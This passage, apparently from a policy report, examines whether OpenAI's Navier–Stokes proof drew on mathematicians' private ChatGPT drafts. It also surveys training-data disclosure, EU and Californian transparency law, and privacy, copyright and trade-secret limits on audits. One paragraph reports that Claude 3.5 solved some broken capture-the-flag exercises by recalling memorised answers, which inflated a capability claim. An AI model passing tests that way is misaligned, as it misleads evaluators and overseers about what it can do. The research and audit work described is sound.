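The argument spread beyond the two teams. Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter about AI companies racing to solve famous problems. They complained that hurried announcements left no time to cite earlier work properly, and that these announcements raised serious questions about attribution and plagiarism.

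### User conversations as training data

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on content from its business products or API. A mathematician's drafts could therefore enter the training data, but Popular AI found no evidence that Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts did.

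A user's drafts could enter the training data as text or in another form. Suppose a user spends a week working with a model on a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof. The developer could remove the user's name and add the whole conversation to the training text. It could instead turn the lemma into a reinforcement-learning task, or use the user's reactions to teach the model which approaches are promising. "De-identified data derived from usage" could describe any of these, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which.

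In September, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden pointed out that removing names protects a user's identity but not an unpublished idea. Thom had co-written both of the earlier papers behind the key step in OpenAI's proof about non-sofic groups, and he and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, he asked OpenAI in August whether those conversations were in the training data or available to the model while it worked on the proof. Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, replied, "that did not happen."

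After reading OpenAI's more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, Thom called this reply dishonest. He thinks the reply could only have been about direct access, since it gave no basis for ruling out training. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that on 29 June he had switched off training on his conversations. That doesn't show whether OpenAI had trained on earlier ones. Thom was also surprised that the model had used his approach, because most researchers preferred another.

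It is reasonable for Thom to ask what the denial is based on, because a developer that can't rule out an influence in one case should be able to explain how it ruled one out in another. But OpenAI may have checked his case and found nothing, and the model could have learned the approach from the published papers alone. Thom does not claim to have proof that OpenAI used his conversations.

### What evidence would answer the question

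Anyone can already compare the two teams' papers. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Buckmaster disputes this, according to Live Science. A useful comparison would set aside everything that both teams could have taken from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and look for steps that appear in both new proofs but nowhere in the earlier literature. Such a step would be a good reason to examine the training data, but it would not prove that the model had seen the drafts, since two teams extending the same papers can have the same idea. Even if the proofs are very different, the model could have taken a useful hint from the drafts.

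When the dispute began, outsiders could not test the model with methods such as membership inference, because OpenAI had not released it. Other evidence would have to come from the company's records and from the pair.

**Account settings.** The pair could state which products and plans they used and when, if ever, they opted out of training. OpenAI could confirm this from its own records. If every session was on an account excluded from training, the drafts should not have been in the data. They could still have been included if OpenAI applied the exclusion wrongly, or if the pair rated the conversations, because OpenAI's terms allow it to train on rated conversations even after an opt-out. If the settings permitted training, this would show only that OpenAI was allowed to use the drafts.

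A **training-set manifest** lists the datasets that went into a model, the dates they cover and the stage at which the developer used them. OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, and that it switched its agents to a further-trained version during the project. These dates don't rule out that the model trained on the August sessions, though two weeks would be quick for collecting, filtering and using them. A manifest showing that the newest user data came from June would rule out the August argument as a source, but not the drafts from earlier in the year.

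The manifest would also have to cover any older models that wrote practice problems for the new one. An outsider would need some assurance that the manifest was complete and that nobody had changed it after the dispute began. A dated commitment to the data could help provide that assurance.

The pair could give their drafts to a third party, who would search the datasets for them by wording, by formula and, using embeddings, by meaning. The drafts will share much with the published papers they build on, so the search should focus on what appears only in the drafts. According to Buckmaster, the earlier work had established blowup with rough forces, and the pair extended it to smooth ones. The steps that made this extension possible would be the best things to search for.

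The search would have to include reinforcement-learning tasks and synthetic examples. Finding nothing in the text would not rule out indirect uses, such as training the model's preferences on a user's reactions. Finding a draft would show that the model had trained on it, but not that the model needed it to produce the result.

In November 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to The New York Times and other plaintiffs. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected that nobody had first narrowed the request to relevant conversations. A search for the pair's own drafts, with their consent, would be much narrower, although near matches could still expose other users' conversations.

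The agents' logs would contain their prompts, the pages they opened and the messages they exchanged. These logs are the best evidence of what information the model had while it was solving the problem. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the agents had no live web access. An investigator could use the logs to check whether the agents had live web access and to confirm the date of the stored internet copy. To check whether anyone had looked at the pair's prompts, the investigator would need records of which employees opened which user data.

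The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 700 years to read them without stopping. The practical method is to start from the finished proof and use software to trace each important step back to its first appearance. If an agent opened a paper just before proposing a step, the paper is the likely source. If the agents reached the step after many failed attempts, that suggests they worked it out, though they may have learned in training which attempts were worth making. A step that appears suddenly could be a memory from training or a new idea.

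OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts and, later, the proof. The prompts would help establish how much people contributed, but the pair would need the full logs to see what the agents read.

OpenAI could run a comparison using a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before any training on data that could include the drafts. It would give this earlier model the same problem, tools and stored copy of the internet. If the earlier model found the proof, that would be very strong evidence in OpenAI's favor, because it would show that the drafts were not necessary, provided nobody had put the now-published results into the prompts or the stored pages.

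Failure would be harder to interpret, because an earlier checkpoint is usually a weaker model. OpenAI could reduce this problem by continuing training from that checkpoint on the same data without the user conversations, but that would cost much more. One failed run would also prove little, since even a model that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, three attempts at Navier–Stokes alone would cost nearly $20 million.

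A shorter experiment would start just before the agents produced the main idea. The investigator would use the logs to find what information the agents had at that point, give it to the earlier checkpoint, and see how often the checkpoint produces the same idea. Each run would be short enough to repeat many times. But the agents' notes could already contain a hint that came from the drafts, so the investigator would have to choose the starting point carefully.

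## What developers disclose about their training data

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, most of the evidence about what the model trained on is in OpenAI's records. Developers publish some information about their training data, partly by choice and partly because laws in Europe and California now require it. This information helps to check a claim that a capability is new only if it is specific enough.

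| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A general description, such as "public web data" | Almost nothing | Everything else |
| A list of sources | Whether a named source contains the test material | Which version the developer used, what it filtered out, and whether the list is complete |
| Overlap figures with a method | Whether the method could have caught copies or paraphrases | The figures |
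| A searchable index | Whether a given wording occurs | That the index covers every training stage |
| The data itself | Anything the outsider can afford to search for | That the developer trained on this data |

A list of sources can refute a claim more easily than it can confirm one. If a developer says its model never saw a translation but lists a bilingual corpus, the claim is false. A list without such a corpus doesn't confirm the claim, because translations may still be scattered through ordinary web pages, as they were in PaLM's data.

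### Who reports train-test overlap

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues surveyed the flagship models of 30 developers, using benchmark results released before September 2024. A model scored 1 if its training data was public, or if its developer had published specific figures for the overlap between that data and the benchmarks it reported and clearly described how it got them. Removing test items before training counted as reporting an overlap of zero. All other models scored 0.

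Nine models scored 1. Four had open training data: Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2. For the other five, OpenAI had published an analysis of GPT-4, Meta of Llama 3.1, Alibaba of Qwen2, Writer of Palmyra and Apple of its Apple Intelligence models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0 because the description of the method lacked detail, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 scored 0 because there was no analysis. The researchers then contacted the developers of models that had scored 0 and obtained new information about three. The abstract counts these three in addition to the nine, but a later passage includes them in the nine.

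The survey did not assess the methods behind the overlap figures, so a score of 1 doesn't mean the figures are reliable. GPT-4 received a 1 with its 50-character match, which misses most reworded questions.

Overlap figures can also be too high. When Zhang and colleagues searched The Pile, an open text collection, for benchmark material, some matches were leaked questions, but others were news quotations, legal formulas or stock phrases. One match with the LSAT, the American law school admission test, was "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". These 14 words are enough to count as a match in a 13-gram search, but they only suggest that the collection contains LSAT questions or similar ones. A single percentage for a benchmark doesn't distinguish such phrases from leaked answers.

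The researchers first proposed a standard protocol, with shared benchmarks and scripts, so that figures from different developers would be comparable. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives. They now ask only that developers release their training data or publish overlap figures, calculated by any method, for the public benchmarks they report.

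They argue that overlap figures would have exposed some inflated claims. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic described a "zero to one" moment in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The research organisation Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had solved some broken exercises by recalling answers. Readers would have learned from overlap figures that the answers were in the training data, but not how many of the model's successes depended on them.

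### System cards and the Transparency Index

Developers publish a system card or model card with most major models, which covers safety tests at length but training data only briefly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the training-data passages OpenAI, Google and Mistral published for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models fell far short of what EU law requires. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* listed their training data and methods as undisclosed.

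Some documentation describes decontamination. Anthropic described its procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 in enough detail that Spiesberger and colleagues could rebuild it, and they found that it removed few semantic duplicates. With this detail, outsiders can test the method without seeing Anthropic's training data, but they can't learn what it found there.

A developer can also disclose when it wrote its tests. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to clarify which of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) it had built after training. The timing matters for a claim that good behaviour generalizes, because the model cannot have trained on those tests, though it may have trained on similar ones.

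*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the newest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern how a company acquired and processed its data and what the data contains. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the scoring, since the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

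IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A company can therefore be open about nearly everything else and still leave out what a reader needs to judge its claims about test scores. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer are among the 13, and all had passed the 2024 survey. These four may have disclosed less about their newer models, or the index may have applied a stricter standard.

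Developers can also publish a model's weights without being open about its data. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, although both release their weights.

### Cursor's code in Grok 4.5

Developers sometimes disclose a specific contamination problem without being asked. In July 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.5, a model they had trained together, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor explained in a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that "an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase was accidentally included in training". This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out. It said the exact impact was unclear and that it had removed the data for future models.

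CursorBench is Cursor's internal test for coding agents. Epoch AI describes its tasks as ambiguous jobs across several files, taken from real sessions in the editor. Presumably some of the tasks involve Cursor's own code. If so, the snapshot would have exposed the model to the files it had to work on, and perhaps to finished versions of the changes.

The footnote identifies the material that entered the training data and the benchmark it affected, which is more than most system cards do. It is believable, because Cursor had nothing to gain by inventing a reason to drop a score. But it doesn't give the date of the snapshot, the training stage, the number of tasks affected or how Cursor discovered the problem. Outsiders can't work these out, because the benchmark and the codebase are private. Cursor could have estimated the effect by writing new tasks on code outside the snapshot and comparing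 Grok 4.5 with rival models on the old and new tasks.

The disclosure was also easy to miss. handyai noted in *Model Drop* that SpaceXAI had published no model card for Grok 4.5. A chart caption on Cursor's product page listed CursorBench among the model's results, even though the announcement had excluded it. Cursor has since updated the benchmark and reports that Grok 4.7 scores 48.6% on version 4.1. The company says the old snapshot is no longer in the training data, but outsiders cannot check this.

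### The EU's public summary

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source models, must publish a summary of the content used to train them. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

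| Part of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| All text | Its approximate size, or one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one and a general description of the others |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images or other media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
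| Websites the provider crawled | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, or fewer for small companies |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Most recent data | The month and year of collection |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. English Wikipedia would fall far below that threshold. A benchmark with 500 questions of 200 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, which is one three-millionth of the threshold.

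The list of websites is similarly limited. It would probably include GitHub, which hosts copies of many benchmarks, but would not show which pages the provider used. It would probably not include a mathematician's personal site with an early sketch of a proof.

The summary could refute a few novelty claims. If a provider ticks the box for user conversations, it can't claim that no user's work entered the training data. A description of the languages covered might have corrected the *60 Minutes* claim about PaLM, though not Pichai's claim about translations. But the template focuses on the EU's official languages, which don't include Bengali.

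The date of the most recent data is probably the most useful item for an evaluator who tests models on new problems, because providers must state the month in a document that a regulator can penalise them for. They must also say whether training continues on newer data.

The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on content from a particular website. A benchmark author who owns the rights to the test questions could therefore ask about the site that hosts them. However, providers don't have to answer, and an answer about one site wouldn't cover copies elsewhere.

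Providers have to publish a training-data summary only when they put a model on the EU market. OpenAI had not released its model when it announced the Navier–Stokes proofs, so it did not yet have to publish one. Developers can therefore announce results from internal models months before any disclosure is required.

### What the published summaries contain

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published a summary of their training data. The Commission could not enforce the duty to publish one until August. The researchers found only five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and considered four of them adequate. They argued that if small teams could produce these summaries, large companies could too.

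The number of summaries grew quickly once enforcement approached. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, listed 80. The lab had given 64 of them two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) describes the grading method. The tracker also listed 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, that had no summary but needed one in the lab's view.

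Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. On the same two measures, GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. The summary shared by Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Among developers that release their weights, NVIDIA got a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 models, and DeepSeek got a D+ on both measures for DeepSeek-V4. The tracker listed no summaries from Alibaba or Moonshot. The grades mainly reflect what the law requires, so even an A doesn't mean an outsider could check a benchmark score.

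AIAL's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), explains some of the low grades. Most providers named Common Crawl as a source but did not say which edition they used. The edition matters because one can contain most of a benchmark and another almost none of it, as with GSM8K. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although providers are asked to in the template. Some used wording such as "may use", which makes it unclear whether they took the steps they described.

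It can also be unclear which model a summary describes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A shared description may not show an evaluator testing a later release what data had been added since, though the template requires updates when further training changes the content of the summary.

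### What regulators can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office does this work. The office was expected to start with widespread problems such as safety and security (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*).

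The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It had also contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary, and it wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators.

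These powers are of limited use for checking novelty claims. The European Commission says that the AI Office will check whether a summary is properly filled in, but not whether a provider trained on specific content. Article 91 of the Act allows the office to request further information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 allows access to the model, including its source code, but does not mention the training data. The office could ask about contamination if a provider's safety case depended on a test score, but a company that exaggerates the originality of a proof is probably not breaking the Act.

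The Act allows more access to training data for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control medical devices. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access, including remote access, to the data used to train, validate and test such a system, where this is necessary for their work. Outside assessors have a similar right when they certify a system, but developers assess most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses themselves. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

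With full access, an authority could run every search described earlier and check a score claim properly. But its purpose would be to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it would have to keep trade secrets confidential. A model that proves theorems isn't high-risk under the Act. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model may hold only its own fine-tuning data, and it is unclear whether the authority could demand the pretraining data from the model's developer.

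### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets online if the system was released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points, which can be a general range. They must also state when they collected the data, how they cleaned it and whether they used synthetic data.

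The law has no equivalent of the EU's 3% threshold, so a small dataset could in principle appear in the summary, but the summary only has to be "high-level", which lets developers name categories instead of individual datasets. Developers have to describe any cleaning, which could include decontamination, but they don't have to publish what it removed or how much overlap remained. Outsiders could use these disclosures to find a claim that contradicts a named source or a collection date, but not to confirm that a benchmark or proof was absent from the training data.

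xAI sued to overturn the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

### Provenance records

An outsider checking a novelty claim from documentation would need a training-set manifest, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute. The manifest would also have to include each dataset's exact version and what the developer filtered out or rewrote. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet covering its composition, collection and processing. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the provenance and curation of their data for the AI Office, but they don't have to publish this documentation.

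Pretraining and fine-tuning data need separate records. Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* that the European Open Source AI Index evaluates them separately because developers often publish the fine-tuning data and keep the rest private. The fine-tuning data alone is useful for checking a claim about a score, but much less useful for checking a claim that a skill emerged without demonstrations, because demonstrations could be anywhere in the pretraining text.

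A good record of training data can reveal mistakes before anyone searches the text. For example, a record of each benchmark's source and label would have let a reader spot the error that put GPQA's test questions into the data for Soofi S, though it would not have revealed the translations in PaLM's web pages.

Developers may not have such records themselves. Zhang and colleagues warn that companies may not keep good track of what counts as training data across the stages of training. How a company produces a record also affects what it includes. Cursor's code entered Grok 4.5's training data by accident, so it would have appeared in a log that the training software writes as it reads each file, but not in a list of the datasets that engineers meant to use.

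## Privacy, copyright and trade secrets as limits on access

Developers that keep good records of their training data still have reasons not to show them to outsiders. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists three main risks of outside access: researchers could be sued over copyright or breach of contract, developers could lose trade secrets and weaken their controls against misuse, and people whose details are in the data could be exposed. NTIA still thought evaluators needed access, and recommended vetting them and controlling what they could see.

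### Personal data

A web crawl contains people's names, addresses and illnesses, and chat logs contain things people would never post in public. Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 passwords, keys and other credentials that still worked (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). One gave access to personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Another, a lending company's cloud key, was there because someone had pasted code into a chatbot. The conversation became part of a research dataset, and about 18 copies of it spread. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but it did check that the credentials worked. A developer's private collection of user conversations could well contain more.

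The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes information about identifiable people to have one of six legal grounds. Showing the data to an auditor and searching it both count as processing. An auditor who decides independently what to search for will probably need its own legal ground. Accountants can rely on their legal duty to audit a company's books, as ciferi explains in a guide for audit firms, but no EU law requires an audit of a novelty claim. Nobody could ask everyone mentioned in a web crawl for consent, so the most likely ground is "legitimate interest".

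The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, explains the test for this ground in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is about developing and using AI models, but the test has the same three steps for an audit:

1. The developer or a third party must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. "Finding out whether these 500 test questions were in the data" is more likely to qualify than "transparency".
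2. The processing must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work.
3. People's rights must not outweigh the interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect to happen to their data.

If new test problems can settle a claim about a score, a regulator may decide that auditors relying on legitimate interest don't need to read the training data. The case for access is stronger when the claim is about a skill or a proof, because new problems can't show where those came from. Auditors also need a further exception for health data and other sensitive categories, because legitimate interest alone is not enough.

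A developer could replace names with codes before an auditor sees the data. The EU's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). An EU agency had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and sent some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte. As datenschutz notizen explains, the agency replaced the names with random codes and kept the only key. The court held that such data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. But the agency still had to tell the commenters in advance that it would pass on their comments, because it could identify them. A developer that wants to allow audits should therefore tell users, when it collects their conversations, that auditors may receive them.

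Replacing names with codes works less well for free text, because people mention their employer, their street or their child's school. A mathematician's unpublished lemma may identify its author to others in the field. An auditor can often find the author of a public web page by pasting a sentence from it into a search engine.

EU data protection law may change. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission wanted coded data to stop counting as personal data for anyone who lacks the means to identify the people in it. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for how data is coded. They would also write into the GDPR that developing or operating an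 AI system can be a legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that this is not yet law and that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It is unclear whether an outside audit would count as part of developing or operating a system.

### Counts with added noise

A developer could also publish statistics instead of showing anyone the text, but even a count can reveal private information about someone. Suppose a developer reports that 412 conversations mention a rare disease, then reports 411 after one user deletes their only conversation. Anyone who knows about the deletion learns that the user had discussed the disease.

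Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to the answers. A procedure *M* for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Every answer is then nearly as likely without the record as with it. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 if ε is 0.1, and at most 2.72 if ε is 1.

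The noise added to a count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has a sharp peak at zero. For example, Google could have set ε to 0.1 and published a noisy count of the passages in PaLM's data that contained a Bengali translation. The true count was 16,138, and the published count would be within 30 of it in 95% of cases. That is accurate enough to show that the data contained thousands of such passages, while revealing almost nothing about any single one.

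However, an investigator tracing a proof may need to know whether the data contains a single document. Suppose the data is equally likely to contain one copy of a draft or none. The investigator's best strategy is to guess that the draft is there if the noisy count is above 0.5. This guess would be right 52% of the time with ε at 0.1 and 70% with ε at 1.

This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a better way of adding noise can't avoid it. If S is the set of answers that the investigator would read as a match, the inequality means that the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate. With ε at 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the investigator would detect a draft that was in the data at most 2.7% of the time. Differential privacy is designed to prevent membership inference, which includes searching for a single draft.

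Noise can also hide the leak of a whole benchmark. If one file contains all 500 questions, adding that file to the data raises the number of questions found from 0 to 500. To protect the file, the noise has to be large enough to hide that change.

For many checks, the auditor can protect privacy without adding noise by supplying the test questions or proof to search for and looking only at the passages that match. Finding a published exam question in a web crawl reveals little about anyone. The privacy objection is much stronger for user conversations and for searches by meaning, which require someone to read the near matches. A search for Buckmaster and Alpöge's Navier–Stokes drafts might turn up private work on the same equations by other mathematicians, and Buckmaster and Alpöge can't consent for them.

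### Evidence for copyright lawsuits

An auditor who searches training data for one textbook problem may find the whole textbook. If the auditor records this, the publisher can ask a court for the report. Developers have good reason to expect such requests, since some organisations that commented to the NTIA wanted creators to be able to request access to datasets to find their own works. A developer can avoid creating this evidence by never searching its data. Privacy law can also discourage searches, because the EDPB says that unlawful use of personal data in training can affect whether a developer may lawfully operate the model.

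Developers may also say that they can't determine the copyright status of their data. In June 2026, California lawmakers were considering AB 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the information needed to do this often doesn't exist. A novelty check requires much less information, because the auditor needs to know whether a text is in the data, not who owns it.

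Refusing an audit gives a developer limited protection, because copyright holders who sue can already ask a court to let them inspect the data. Courts then issue protective orders, which restrict who may see the data and what they may use it for. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI's request to block California's AB 2013, cites one such order from the authors' lawsuit *Tremblay v. OpenAI* as a sign that courts treat training data as a trade secret. But inspections under such orders, usually in a secure room, also show that a developer can let outsiders examine its data without making it public.

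A developer and an auditor can agree on similar limits by contract. The auditor might promise to report only on the agreed question and to delete everything else, but a court could still order it to hand over its notes. A law could stop copyright holders from using audit findings, but they would reasonably object that it protected developers who had infringed their rights. The risk that findings will be used against developers is hard to remove, so developers will probably prefer narrow searches to broad ones.

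### Legal risks for auditors

Auditors face legal risks too. They may infringe copyright by copying a dataset to search it, or break the developer's terms of use by getting a model to reproduce its training text. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects auditors from legal action if they follow set conditions.

AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* describes a proposal for legal and technical protections. The legal protection would cover researchers who follow a company's rules for reporting flaws and can justify their work in court if necessary. The technical protection would stop companies from suspending such researchers' accounts for this work. The Knight Institute, which has long sought similar protection for people who study social media platforms, supports extending it to AI research. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research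 Safe Harbor* (2026) reports on a voluntary version, a standard authorisation that companies can give testers.

American law only partly protects AI researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office did not grant AI researchers an exemption, partly because it thought the section didn't apply to several common research techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that researchers can cite this opinion when they face legal threats, but that other techniques may still be illegal.

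These safe harbours mainly help people who test a model from outside, for example by prompting it to recite benchmark answers. They don't give anyone access to the training data. AI as Normal Technology mentions a separate proposal by the Algorithmic Justice League to protect auditors of proprietary systems, which is closer to what a novelty audit would need.

Auditors may also be held liable for faulty audits, and the NTIA asks whether they should be liable to the public as well as to their clients. Suppose an auditor certifies that a proof is new and someone later finds a draft of it in the training data. Investors who relied on the certificate might sue. An auditor who feared this would certify only that it had searched certain datasets by a certain method without finding the proof, which is more accurate than "the result is new" but less useful for publicity.

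### Trade secrets

In its motion, xAI argues that AI companies do not all use the same data, and that a model stands out largely because of data its rivals lack. The company claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in how it mixes and cleans them. Most developers looking for legal text would think of court websites, but fewer might think of the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office. A rival that learned about such a source could collect the same material. American courts can protect a new combination of public information as a trade secret. Since a 1984 Supreme Court case, they have also been able to treat a trade secret as property that the government may not take without compensation.

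The judge who refused to block AB 2013 in March 2026 accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But according to PPC Land (2026), xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI's argument that the law forces it to speak was stronger, and the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force while the case is pending.

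xAI also told the court that consumers care much more about how a model performs than about its datasets. Yet the same motion cites the models' benchmark rankings as proof of how valuable those datasets are. If the datasets contained the test questions, the rankings would prove much less, so anyone who cares about performance has a reason to ask about the data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, includes contamination among the public's reasons for wanting this information.

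Hattingh distinguishes a general description from a recipe. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model, and think the procedure is the most likely to reveal trade secrets. They consider training data alone a poor basis for an audit, but their example is whether a hiring tool discriminates, which depends on how the finished tool behaves. A novelty claim is about the data itself, so an auditor checking one needs the data and a record of when the developer used each part, but not most of the procedure.

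Many of the questions in a novelty check also have short answers that would tell a rival little.

| Question | What the auditor could publish | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Are these 500 test questions in the data? | Number of exact and reworded matches at each training stage | Almost nothing |
| Did decontamination work? | Number of matches before and after | How well the filter works, but not how |
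| Was a draft of this proof in the data? | Yes or no, and the training stage | Possibly one source, if the answer is yes |
| Did the data contain demonstrations of this skill? | A range, such as "more than 10,000" | Roughly how much of this material the developer used |
| What sources did the developer use, and in what proportions? | Very little without revealing the recipe | The recipe |

Cursor's footnote about Grok 4.5 shows that this can work, because it disclosed the contamination without revealing anything about the rest of the mixture.

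Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if someone asks enough questions. A rival could submit pages from Justia as "test questions" and learn from the matches that xAI had used the site. Access therefore has to include checks on who is asking and limits on what they can ask.

The auditor may also need to see more than it publishes. It has to know every source and filter to say with confidence that a proof was absent from the training data. It can promise to keep these secret, but its employees can't forget what they have learned if they later join a rival of the developer. A developer can therefore reasonably object to particular auditors, but this doesn't justify refusing every audit.

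### Hazardous material and attackers

Some training data is dangerous in itself. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the research and advocacy group CAIDP, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It adds that without transparency, nobody can tell whether developers have removed that data. This is a good argument for checking the data, but a search that finds leftover material also shows where it is. The documents a developer removed may be even more sensitive, because the filter has gathered the most dangerous texts in one place. An auditor checking the filter would need to look at some of them.

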